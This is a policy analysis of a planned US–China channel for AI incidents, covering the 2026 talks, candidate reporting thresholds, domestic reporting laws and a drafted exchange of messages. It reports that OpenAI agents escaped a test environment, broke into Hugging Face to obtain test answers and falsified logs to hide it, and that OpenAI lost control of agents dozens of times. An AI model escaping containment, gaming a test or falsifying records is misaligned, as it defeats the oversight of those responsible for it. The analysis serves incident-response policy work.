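Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on Sunday 20 September. The next day he told CNBC that they had agreed on a formal dialogue, including an "incident line" for communicating about AI safety incidents. He said the two sides next wanted to discuss protocols and agree on the leading dangers, and he mentioned non-state hackers and uncontrollable agents. They would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, according to the news report *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. Bessent seems to have been the line's main advocate. InfoCom, a Greek technology magazine, reported that he had focused on it in the meetings to prepare for the summit.

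The agents he meant were AI systems that carry out a series of actions, such as using websites, with little human direction. In July nearly 700 of them, built with OpenAI models, had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Bessent blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face attack, "not a bunch of agents". Holding management responsible may be a sound rule for American regulators, but it does not settle what Washington would owe another government if an American company's agents entered that government's systems.

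On 24 September, the spokesman for China's commerce ministry described the New York talks more narrowly, as the first AI dialogue held under the US–China economic and trade consultation mechanism, then in its eighth round (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Some reports therefore call them the first AI dialogue between the two countries, although the Geneva talks took place more than two years earlier.

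Xi was at the White House that same day. Before the summit, Trump had written that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same. Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control (Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*).

The American announcement came late on 25 September in a fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese government published its own text on 26 September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American wording, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two passages together:

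| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

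Trump prefers to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. According to the White House, the two leaders agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese government did not use it in its text. The administration applies the term to AI in general, so the two versions of the promise cover the same technology.

The difference over dates is also small. A meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese, and a meeting in December would have been late under both. More importantly, both governments agreed "to establish" a channel, but neither claimed to have done so, and the White House gave no date for it to start working.

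On 28 September a reporter asked Guo whether the bilateral dialogue was enough to govern AI worldwide. Guo said that China was willing to continue the exchanges but regarded the United Nations as the main channel for global governance (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Trump was wary for a different reason, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). An incident channel is compatible with both positions because it does not limit what either country may build.

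### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue. He said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said they had agreed on a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

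Neither government used the word "serious" in the sentence it published in September. The word would limit the channel to emergencies, whereas without it officials could also send routine notices like those that make up much of the nuclear risk reduction centres' work. Bessent may have been summarising when he used the word, but a speech by one side's negotiator cannot establish what both governments agreed.

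Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the Chinese account, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, does not mention the incident channel in its report of the meeting. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted AI regulation for safety and would work together on reasonable rules (Reuters' *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*). On the same trip, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so it is unclear what rules he had in mind.

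On 20 November Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that both presidents wanted people to take part in any military decision an AI system makes, and that the technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes his words beside the Chinese version, which mentions human control but not the military.

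VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a commitment than the November 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons but was put in writing by both governments. Bessent's account of what Xi said may well be accurate, but Beijing has not publicly accepted it, and a Chinese officer could not be expected to follow a rule known only from an American television interview.

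The rule is also vague. Centrum.cz points out that requiring a commander to approve each strike would be very different from letting the commander approve an entire operation in advance and leave the rest to software. The governments would also have to decide which actions count as major, and neither has explained how it would check the other's compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. He said that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on machine recommendations.

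Even with human control over weapons, the two governments would still need an incident channel. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not weapons, and no army had deployed them. If similar agents entered a Chinese power company's network, the United States could be honoring its commitment on military decisions and still need to explain the intrusion to China.

### Did the November dialogue take place?

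The promise of another exchange in November most naturally means another session between the officials who run the dialogue, and there is little evidence that one took place. On a looser reading, the two presidents kept the promise by discussing AI that month. In September, the Korea Times had interpreted the promise as referring to their meeting at the APEC summit.

Shortly after the Shenzhen meeting, the Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed a session for 27 November and were preparing it under the trade consultation mechanism. That report is the only source for the date. A photo caption published on 24 November with an essay by Gilad Abiri on the Chinese news site Caixin still described the next dialogue as scheduled for November, which suggests that Caixin's editors did not count the presidents' meeting. It is uncertain whether the officials met on the 27th.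 UDN also reported that the deadline agreed in September was the fourth quarter of the year. If the negotiators agreed to that between themselves, a December meeting would still meet their deadline, regardless of what the published texts promised.

There is no public sign that the channel is operating. InfoCom reviewed the American announcement in September and found no start date, and in November Bessent was still describing an agreement to set the channel up. Officials may have privately exchanged phone numbers or email addresses, which would take little time, but a contact list does not ensure that a message sent at night reaches someone who knows how to respond.

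The next opportunity to announce progress is the G20 summit, which the United States will host in Miami in December. Trump and Xi are likely to meet there for the fourth time in 2026. The September texts set no task for that meeting. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, thinks a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). More realistically, each government could name the office that will send and receive messages. Outsiders would learn more about the channel from that small announcement than from another statement about human control.

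### What the published texts leave open

Stephen Wu, who runs the investment fund Carthage Capital, told the news agency AFP that the real questions were who sits at each end and whether the agreement defines an incident. He asked whether a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI, or a market crash would count. The published texts don't cover any of these points, nor do they specify what information a message should contain, how quickly one government should send it, or whether the other has to reply.

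Earlier agreements left some of these points open too, which helps to show which omissions matter most:

| | AI channel, September 2026 | Moscow–Washington link, 1963 | US–China defence line, 2015 annex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasion for use | "SI incidents" or "AI incidents", undefined | "Time of emergency", undefined | Any proposed call, with faster rules in a crisis |
| Who communicates | Not stated | Heads of government | Defence secretary and minister, or substitutes |
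| Readiness | Not stated | Continuous operation | Calls by arrangement |
| Handling of a message | Not stated | Prompt delivery to the head of government | Written answer within 24 hours |
| Duty to report an event | Not stated | None | None |

The Moscow link worked without a definition of "emergency", so the lack of a definition of an AI incident need not prevent an AI line from working, particularly if the line is for presidents or their closest advisers. It is a bigger problem for a duty officer, who would need to know which events to report without asking a minister first. The two governments need to know who will use the line before they can sensibly decide how precise the reporting threshold should be.

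The lack of publicly named offices is harder to excuse. The United States and the Soviet Union settled such practical matters when they signed the 1963 hotline agreement, and the link was running ten weeks later. At the beginning of December, ten weeks after the Washington summit, the public still did not know which American or Chinese agency would answer the AI channel. The comparison is a little unfair, because negotiators in Geneva had worked on the hotline for months before the signing, whereas the presidents in 2026 announced the idea first and left the details for later.

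Requiring a substantive reply would go further than either earlier agreement. Even requiring immediate acknowledgement of receipt would improve on the existing US–China arrangements. This would require little of Beijing, since an official can confirm that a message has arrived without being authorised to discuss it.

### A modest start, and the doubts about it

Supporters of the talks mostly defend them as a beginning. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told VOA that the most realistic goal was for the two countries to start discussing how each sees the risks of advanced AI and what each can do within its own system to reduce them. Melanie Sisson of Brookings expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. On this view, the talks would be useful even if officials only exchanged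 information about recent incidents and safety practices.

The practical case for a channel is stronger than the case for general dialogue. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagined AI agents gaining access to sensitive infrastructure in one of the two countries. He wrote that it was unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack, and called an AI hotline "a step in the right direction". The existing lines are badly suited to such an incident. The military one connects defence ministries and the cyber-crime one was set up for complaints about investigations, but a private company's runaway agent would not be a military movement and might not be a crime.

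Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, is more doubtful. He thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and neither wants to help the other in the meantime. McGuire still sees some value in the dialogue as a confidence-building measure. He and Sisson therefore disagree mainly about whether a small first agreement would lead to a larger one.

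Explanations differ for why Washington was willing to talk. Chan believes that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve discussions. Chinese state media and commentators argued in July that Washington had asked for talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, after China signed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai. They also expected Washington to keep tightening its controls (Asia Times (2026)). It did so on 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, when the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Two Chinese ministries objected.

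A second reason for doubt is that each government's messages could reveal its capabilities to the other. If Washington warned Beijing that an American AI agent had entered a Chinese network, it might have to describe how the agent got in, and so reveal what the model could do and which weakness it had found. If Beijing asked about the intrusion first, it would reveal what its own monitoring could detect. Either government might prefer to say nothing, or might ask questions mainly to collect intelligence. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that whether it lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. The risk of revealing too much is a good reason to keep the first messages short, but a weaker reason to have no channel, because either government could still keep a particular incident secret.

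The Treasury's leading role has attracted less attention, but it is unusual for a crisis line. The other US–China lines belong to presidents, defence officials and police or security ministries, and the Treasury is not an obvious department to handle an AI incident. It was also unusual for Beijing to report on AI safety at a commerce ministry briefing on tariffs. But the arrangement has advantages, since Bessent and He already meet regularly and can both get quick answers from their presidents, which the foreign ministry officials in Geneva probably could not. The Treasury also would not have to run the line it negotiates. Triolo expects that the line would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the two countries' existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies.

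The greater risk is that the channel will depend on the trade talks. China has suspended military contacts several times to show displeasure over other matters, and it could suspend an AI dialogue within the trade mechanism during the next dispute over tariffs or chips. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after the chip restrictions of 16 November, which is mildly reassuring, but that is a short test and both presidents had already committed to the summit. The governments could reduce the risk by agreeing in writing that the channel stays open when they suspend other talks.

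Abiri argues in Caixin that the dialogue should turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. This is close to the exchange on testing that Bessent said he expected, and it might prevent more incidents than a hotline could. But it would also bring the two governments into the argument over regulation that Trump has said he wants to avoid. They can name two offices and test a line without settling that argument. Washington and Moscow also started with the link, which they built in 1963, and agreed only in 1971 on which nuclear accidents they had to report.

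## Which AI incidents should one government report to another?

A government that announces a missile test knows what it will launch, when, and roughly where the missile should land. An AI incident is harder to report because the government may not know about it. In July 2026, OpenAI took about a week to learn that its own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, so Washington had nothing to report to other governments until then.

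Notices of AI incidents would usually start with a company, unlike notices of missile launches, which start with the armed forces that carry them out. The company has to recognise the problem and then tell its government, voluntarily or because the law requires it. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies, universities and specialist groups have much of the knowledge about frontier AI, while governments have the authority to manage a national crisis.

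An accident can also look like a state cyberattack to the victim. Sensors can trace a missile back to its launch site, but an AI agent can travel through other people's accounts and servers. Whoever finds it may see only that a skilled intruder has got in. Xiao, deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that a government with little time and information might mistake a technical failure for a hostile act and retaliate. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* describes a military version of this danger, in which AI-enabled weapons could also fail during the retaliation and make the crisis worse.

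Washington and Beijing have not published a reporting threshold. Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 20 November Trump said he and Xi were going to do "some joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no further details.

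### What would the proposals cover?

Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, give the fullest definition of an AI incident in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They define it as a distinct event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. The definition excludes slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance.

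Three American analysts gave VOA more specific suggestions. Paul Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expected the governments to concentrate on incidents that badly hurt people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that disables a hospital. Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. She added that communication about an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders.

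Triolo's test depends on an act, Chan's on a result, and Sisson's categories on the cause. An agent that escaped from a laboratory and shut down a hospital would qualify on any of these grounds, while one that read a few files on a foreign server would meet only Triolo's test. Sisson's categories are the hardest to use when deciding whether to send a message, because nobody may know on the first day whether the event was an accident. They are more useful for deciding what to do next.

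Elmgren and Koh would exclude clearly hostile acts that a government has attributed to another state, and leave them to other channels. The American message of October 2016 supports this view, since it combined a question with a threat and Moscow denied involvement. But the exclusion can apply only once somebody has established who was responsible, so a government that finds an unexplained intruder in its networks should still be able to ask about it.

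Chinese scholars have published overlapping lists. Xiao suggests communicating about major safety incidents, unexpected behaviour by frontier models, significant AI-enabled cyber events, large failures affecting critical infrastructure, and vulnerabilities in AI systems. A newsletter article from May 2026, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, summarises the views of two other scholars. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants both countries to exchange incident reports on equal terms, focusing on high-risk matters such as cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud and loss of control. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua includes runaway agents, terrorist misuse and deepfakes among the cross-border risks the two countries should assess.

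Loss of control and damage to infrastructure appear on both countries' lists, so they are good candidates for a first agreement. Fraud and deepfakes are less suitable because they are common enough to overwhelm an emergency line, and police can deal with most of them. Cai also says that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that Washington had defined alone, so the two governments would have to write the threshold together. These are scholars' views, and Xiao noted in September that Beijing had not yet published its own agenda.

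American think tanks mostly advise starting small. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, recommends concentrating on extreme risks and on how to test models for them. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a Brookings commentary, proposes a short list ofَ risks to cover, namely AI help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and AI errors that could do catastrophic damage to infrastructure. It suggests that officials discuss these regularly and perhaps promise to contact each other between meetings if something urgent happens. Their earlier piece from May, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, also endorsed Chan's idea of sharing limited information about misuse and safety incidents.

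Triolo proposes that the governments define "red lines" on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think he asks too much, and they may be right, since red lines limit what a government or its companies may do. A reporting threshold requires less, because a government can report an incident without agreeing that anyone broke a rule.

*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) makes the oldest and broadest proposal, an AI version of the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. The AI version could include advance notice of major training runs and new military AI systems. These notices would be the closest equivalent to missile launch notices, because governments or companies plan such events. But competitors would also learn from them when to expect the next model.

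Ruhl also imagined a third country's AI system that starts accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and tries to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure. Bessent's formula would not cover this case, because the model would be neither American nor Chinese.

### Four possible thresholds

Most of these proposals rely on one or more of four tests:

| Reporting threshold | Catches | Misses | Over-reports |
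|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | An agent that shuts down a hospital | Intrusions that somebody stops in time | Accidents in which AI played a small part |
| Loss of control | Agents that escape from a test, even if they do no damage | Criminals using a model that works as they intend | Escapes that never leave the company's network |
| Foreign victim | Unauthorised entry into the other country's systems | Dangers still confined to the developer's country | Trivial entries, such as reading one exposed account |
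| Dangerous capability | A model that could help attackers, before anyone misuses it | Models that nobody has tested properly | Test results that never lead to harm |

Governments could probably agree most easily to report incidents that cause serious harm, but the warning would then come late. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) defines incidents to include events that could have caused harm. Using that definition would add near misses, which are often the most useful events to learn from. But it would have the same weakness as the 1971 agreement, because each government would have to judge what could have happened.

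Requiring governments to report every loss of control would produce many more reports. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its agents' behaviour. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more often than it had disclosed publicly. The lawsuit gives only the state's account, and many of these episodes may have affected nobody outside the company.

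Eighty reports would be far too many for a line between presidents, but a permanently staffed office could handle them. The nuclear risk reduction centres handled far more notices than that each year under New START. Those notices followed fixed formats, however, while each loss of control might need a separate technical explanation. The governments could reduce the number by reporting only escapes in which an agent reached the open internet or another organisation.

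Governments could also set the reporting threshold earlier, at signs that control is weakening. *Ahead of Beijing*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes how IST adapted a method that intelligence agencies use to spot warning signs before a crisis, and how its staff presented the work in Shanghai and Beijing. The method could help a developer decide when to stop a test. If governments used it to decide when to notify a rival, it would produce even more reports than a rule based on actual escapes.

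The foreign-victim test gives a government the clearest reason to report, because something has happened on the other government's territory. Its main problem is that it also covers trivial cases. During the July intrusion, OpenAI's agents also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services, and in two of them only read information. If each service had been abroad, a literal version of Triolo's trigger would have required four more reports. Xiao's suggestion that the governments identify protected categories of critical infrastructure could help. They could report any entry into a protected system at once, and report other entries only if an agent had taken data, changed something or used the account to attack somebody else.

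A capability test would give the earliest warning. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software, and that it would not release the model publicly. OECD's *Anthropic Warns of AI Risks in US-China Competition* (2026) treated the decision to withhold the model as a precaution against an "AI hazard", not as an "AI incident". A channel limited to incidents might therefore not cover such a case.

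Even if it did, a warning might not have helped China much. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos so they could strengthen their systems, but none were Chinese, and MacCarthy and Schonander report that the company refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. An official notice would have told the Chinese government about a danger already reported in the news, without giving it access to Mythos, the best tool for protecting itself.

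The test also depends on developers looking for dangerous capabilities. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results with any release in the previous year, according to figures from the research group Concordia in a column reprinted by Jewish World Review. The others may have tested privately, but a government cannot report results that a company never obtained or never shared with it.

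These findings probably belong in regular meetings instead. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop at the US standards institute, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuing exchange meant for learning and prevention, while incident reporting means giving formal notice of a particular event. Elmgren and Koh use the same distinction.

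A model stolen from a company's computers fits none of the four tests well. The thieves might not have used it yet, and the model itself would not have misbehaved. Elmgren and Koh therefore include theft by third parties in their list of shared risks. But if Washington suspected China of the theft, it would probably not want to report it over this line.

### The Hugging Face intrusion, with the victim abroad

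OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had made them less likely to refuse such work. Its agents escaped the closed test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained solutions to the test. *AI keeps crossing lines*, a newsletter article that relays OpenAI's account, dates the intrusion to 11–13 July.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole intrusion to an autonomous AI system, but the company did not know which model the system used. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

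OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that same day, apparently as a possible victim. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) used OpenAI's presentation at a security conference to reconstruct what followed. On 19 July OpenAI began investigating an attack by its agents on its own systems. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found during the investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the intruder had used them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

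Suppose that Hugging Face had been a Chinese company and that everything else had happened on the same dates:

| Reporting threshold | When events met it | When somebody could have reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | Probably never | Not applicable |
| Loss of control | By 11 July | 19 July at the latest, through OpenAI |
| Foreign victim | 11 July | By 16 July from the Chinese side, 20 July from the American side |
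| Dangerous capability | Unclear, possibly before 11 July | Whenever OpenAI's tests showed it |

Hugging Face found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models on its site. This was much less serious than closing a hospital, and it might not even meet Elmgren and Koh's definition, since no lives were in danger and the company contained the intrusion itself. But a threshold that excludes this case is probably too high, because an unexplained intrusion of this kind could alarm a government even if it did little damage.

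The date for dangerous capability is uncertain because OpenAI was running the test to measure what its models could do. A good result would have suggested that the models could attack real systems, but the intrusion was much stronger evidence that they could.

The main problem for the foreign victim is the gap between 16 and 20 July, because Beijing would have known about the attack for at least four days before Washington could explain it. If Chinese officials had asked on 16 July whether the US government was responsible, Washington could truthfully have said no. But a denial that an American company's software was involved would have been false, even if the officials who gave it believed it. The safest answer would have been that Washington had received the question and was asking American developers.

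A line that carried only Bessent's warnings about a country's own models would have carried nothing during those four days. It would also need to carry questions from a government that had found something it couldn't identify. The 1971 agreement is a precedent, because its duty to notify covers unidentified objects, whoever they belong to.

Contact without specific details would not have been enough. The two companies were in touch on 16 July but did not realise that OpenAI's agents were the intruder. They found out four days later because OpenAI asked about particular credentials. A question from Beijing with a few precise details, such as times and affected accounts, might have led to the answer sooner if Washington had passed it to the right people at each frontier developer.

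### What could the first message contain?

Governments could model the contents of their reports on the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the code requires reports of serious incidents to cover the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role, corrective actions and the root cause. Developers have between 2 and 15 days to send the first report, depending on severity. They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

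That is too slow and too demanding for a first message between governments. Nobody knew the root cause on 16 July, and a government that waited to find out would miss the period when a misunderstanding was most likely. But the two governments could adopt the idea of reporting in stages, sending a short message first and a fuller explanation later.

In the imagined case, they might have exchanged these two messages:

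| Field | Question from Beijing, 16 July | Notice from Washington, 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| What is known | An autonomous AI system entered a Chinese company's network over the weekend and gained access to some internal data and credentials. | The intruder was a group of AI agents that an American company was testing. They left the test environment without permission. |
| What is not known | Which model the system used, who ran it, and whether it reached customers' data. | Whether the agents entered other organisations' systems. |
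| What has been stopped | The company has removed the intruder, closed its way in and begun replacing credentials. | The developer is cancelling the credentials its agents obtained. |
| What help is sought | Please ask American developers whether they recognise this activity, and ask them to keep their records. | Please send the times of the intrusion and a list of affected accounts, so that the developer can compare them with its records. |
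| Next message | Within 24 hours, even if there is nothing new. | Within 24 hours, even if there is nothing new. |

Washington would probably also want to say that no American agency had ordered the intrusion, but it should check first, because a mistake would make Beijing doubt the rest of the message. Beijing could compare the times in the message with the victim's records. A match would show that Washington had found the right agents, but not that they had escaped by accident.

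The victim might also need technical help. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the intruder's activity with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers. A government whose companies had the same problem could ask the other government to arrange access to a model without these blocks.

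Elmgren and Koh suggest basing a standard form on existing work, including the OECD's common reporting framework and the AI Incident Database. A form would save time, and officials could agree beforehand on how to translate terms such as "agent" and "loss of control". They could discuss the root cause at a later meeting. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue to develop shared definitions and notification procedures and to review incidents afterwards. Practice on minor cases would also help. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, call for Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before they face a serious incident.

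### Would a report give away secrets?

The main objection to reporting an incident is that it could reveal a government's capabilities and weaknesses to a rival. To reduce this risk, several of the proposals limit what a message may contain.

Elmgren and Koh would limit messages to factual, technical information about the incident and keep out attribution and intelligence. Singer proposes that in talks about testing, neither side should explain how it tries to get models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge that could increase the danger in fields such as biology. These limits would also suit incident reports. If a model gave someone dangerous biological advice, for example, a government could report that this happened and that the developer withdrew the model, without repeating the question or the answer. Singer also wants the US government to work closely with developers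 so that officials do not reveal company or national secrets by mistake, while remembering that the companies have their own interests.

In the Hugging Face case, the draft message would have revealed very little. OpenAI's statement the next day (OpenAI, 2026) named one of the models and described the agents' escape in more detail than the message does. Hugging Face had also published most of the information in Beijing's question.

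Unrepaired software flaws are a more serious problem. The agents had used a flaw that the software's maker did not know about, and OpenAI reported it to the maker. If Washington had described the flaw to Beijing before a repair was available, Chinese hackers could have used it against anyone running the software. Washington could instead have said only that the agents had used a flaw in another company's product and that the maker knew about it. Chinese users would then have remained exposed until the repair came out, as American users were. Xiao's proposal to include vulnerability notices would therefore need a rule on timing, perhaps that the maker is told first and users in both countries receive the repair on the same day.

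The objection is strongest for reports about dangerous capabilities, because the other government may know nothing about the model until it reads the message. It is much weaker when an incident has a foreign victim, because the victim already has records of the intrusion and the developer's government mainly has to explain where the agents came from. The two governments therefore have good reason to begin by reporting incidents that have crossed the border, and to leave capabilities to regular meetings until they have some experience of protecting each other's information.

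## How would a developer's report reach a foreign government?

For an official warning about an AI system to reach a victim abroad, the developer would have to tell an authority in its own country, which would tell the national body that handles emergencies. That body would contact its foreign counterpart, which would tell the affected organisation. Some laws now require developers to report to an authority at home, but none of the main American, Chinese or EU rules on AI and cyber incidents requires that authority to warn a rival government.

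Paul Triolo told VOA that the United States and China would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Both countries have parts of such a system, but legislators designed them to inform each country's own officials.

### What must companies report at home?

| Rule | In force | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
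|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if people are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later | Developers to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
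| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | From December 2027 | Providers to national market regulators | 2 to 15 days |
| China, cyber-incident reporting measures | 1 November 2025 | Network operators to regulators, police or the cyberspace administration | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most companies |

SB 53 covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which all have their headquarters in California, but it defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Developers must report the loss of control or theft of a model only if somebody dies or is injured. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Finally, they must report a model that deceives them to get around controls, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging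 Face intrusion, in which agents falsified logs, might qualify if the agents also deceived OpenAI. Otherwise, it probably did not have to be reported.

California's emergency office may pass developers' reports to the federal government, after considering trade secrets and national security. California's law does not mention foreign governments, and foreign relations are a federal matter. A report would therefore reach the Chinese government only if a federal official passed it on, and no federal law makes anyone responsible for doing so. New York largely follows California's approach, with a shorter reporting deadline.

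The closest thing to a federal recipient for such a report is an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" that Donald Trump ordered in June 2026. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA would run it with companies that volunteered. It could be a useful link because the Treasury also negotiates with Beijing over the incident channel. But its task is to find and fix software flaws, and companies do not have to tell it when their agents escape.

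The EU's rules cover more incidents. They define a serious incident to include grave damage to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The code of practice gives developers two days to report such a disruption, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm, counted from when they learn their model was involved. The code is voluntary and Meta refused to sign it, but Meta must still report serious incidents.

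The EU also has the clearest provision for sharing a report with another country. Article 78 of the AI Act allows the European Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have a confidentiality agreement with those regulators. So the AI Office may pass on a developer's report but does not have to. Once the rules on high-risk systems apply, national regulators within the EU must immediately tell the Commission about serious incidents involving those systems.

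China's cyber rules produce reports much faster because they put the duty to report on the organisation whose network is affected. Suppose an American developer's agent disables part of a Chinese power company's network. If the damage is serious enough, the company has an hour to report it. In the gravest cases, its regulator has another half an hour to inform the national authorities, so Beijing could know within 90 minutes. The developer in California would have 15 days to report if somebody had been hurt, and might otherwise have no duty to report at all, so Beijing would nearly always be asking about the incident before Washington could explain it.

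The Chinese rules are less helpful if a Chinese developer's agent breaks into an American company, because they do not clearly require a report about damage to someone else's network. China's national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, includes AI security among the risks that officials should prepare for, but it sets no special procedure for warning a foreign government about an AI incident.

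### What does the White House accord add?

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia and Anthropic, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk for xAI. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding", and Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the text leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law.

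The accord sets out four layers of control, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, including to ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor assesses it independently, and a board committee receives reports from both.

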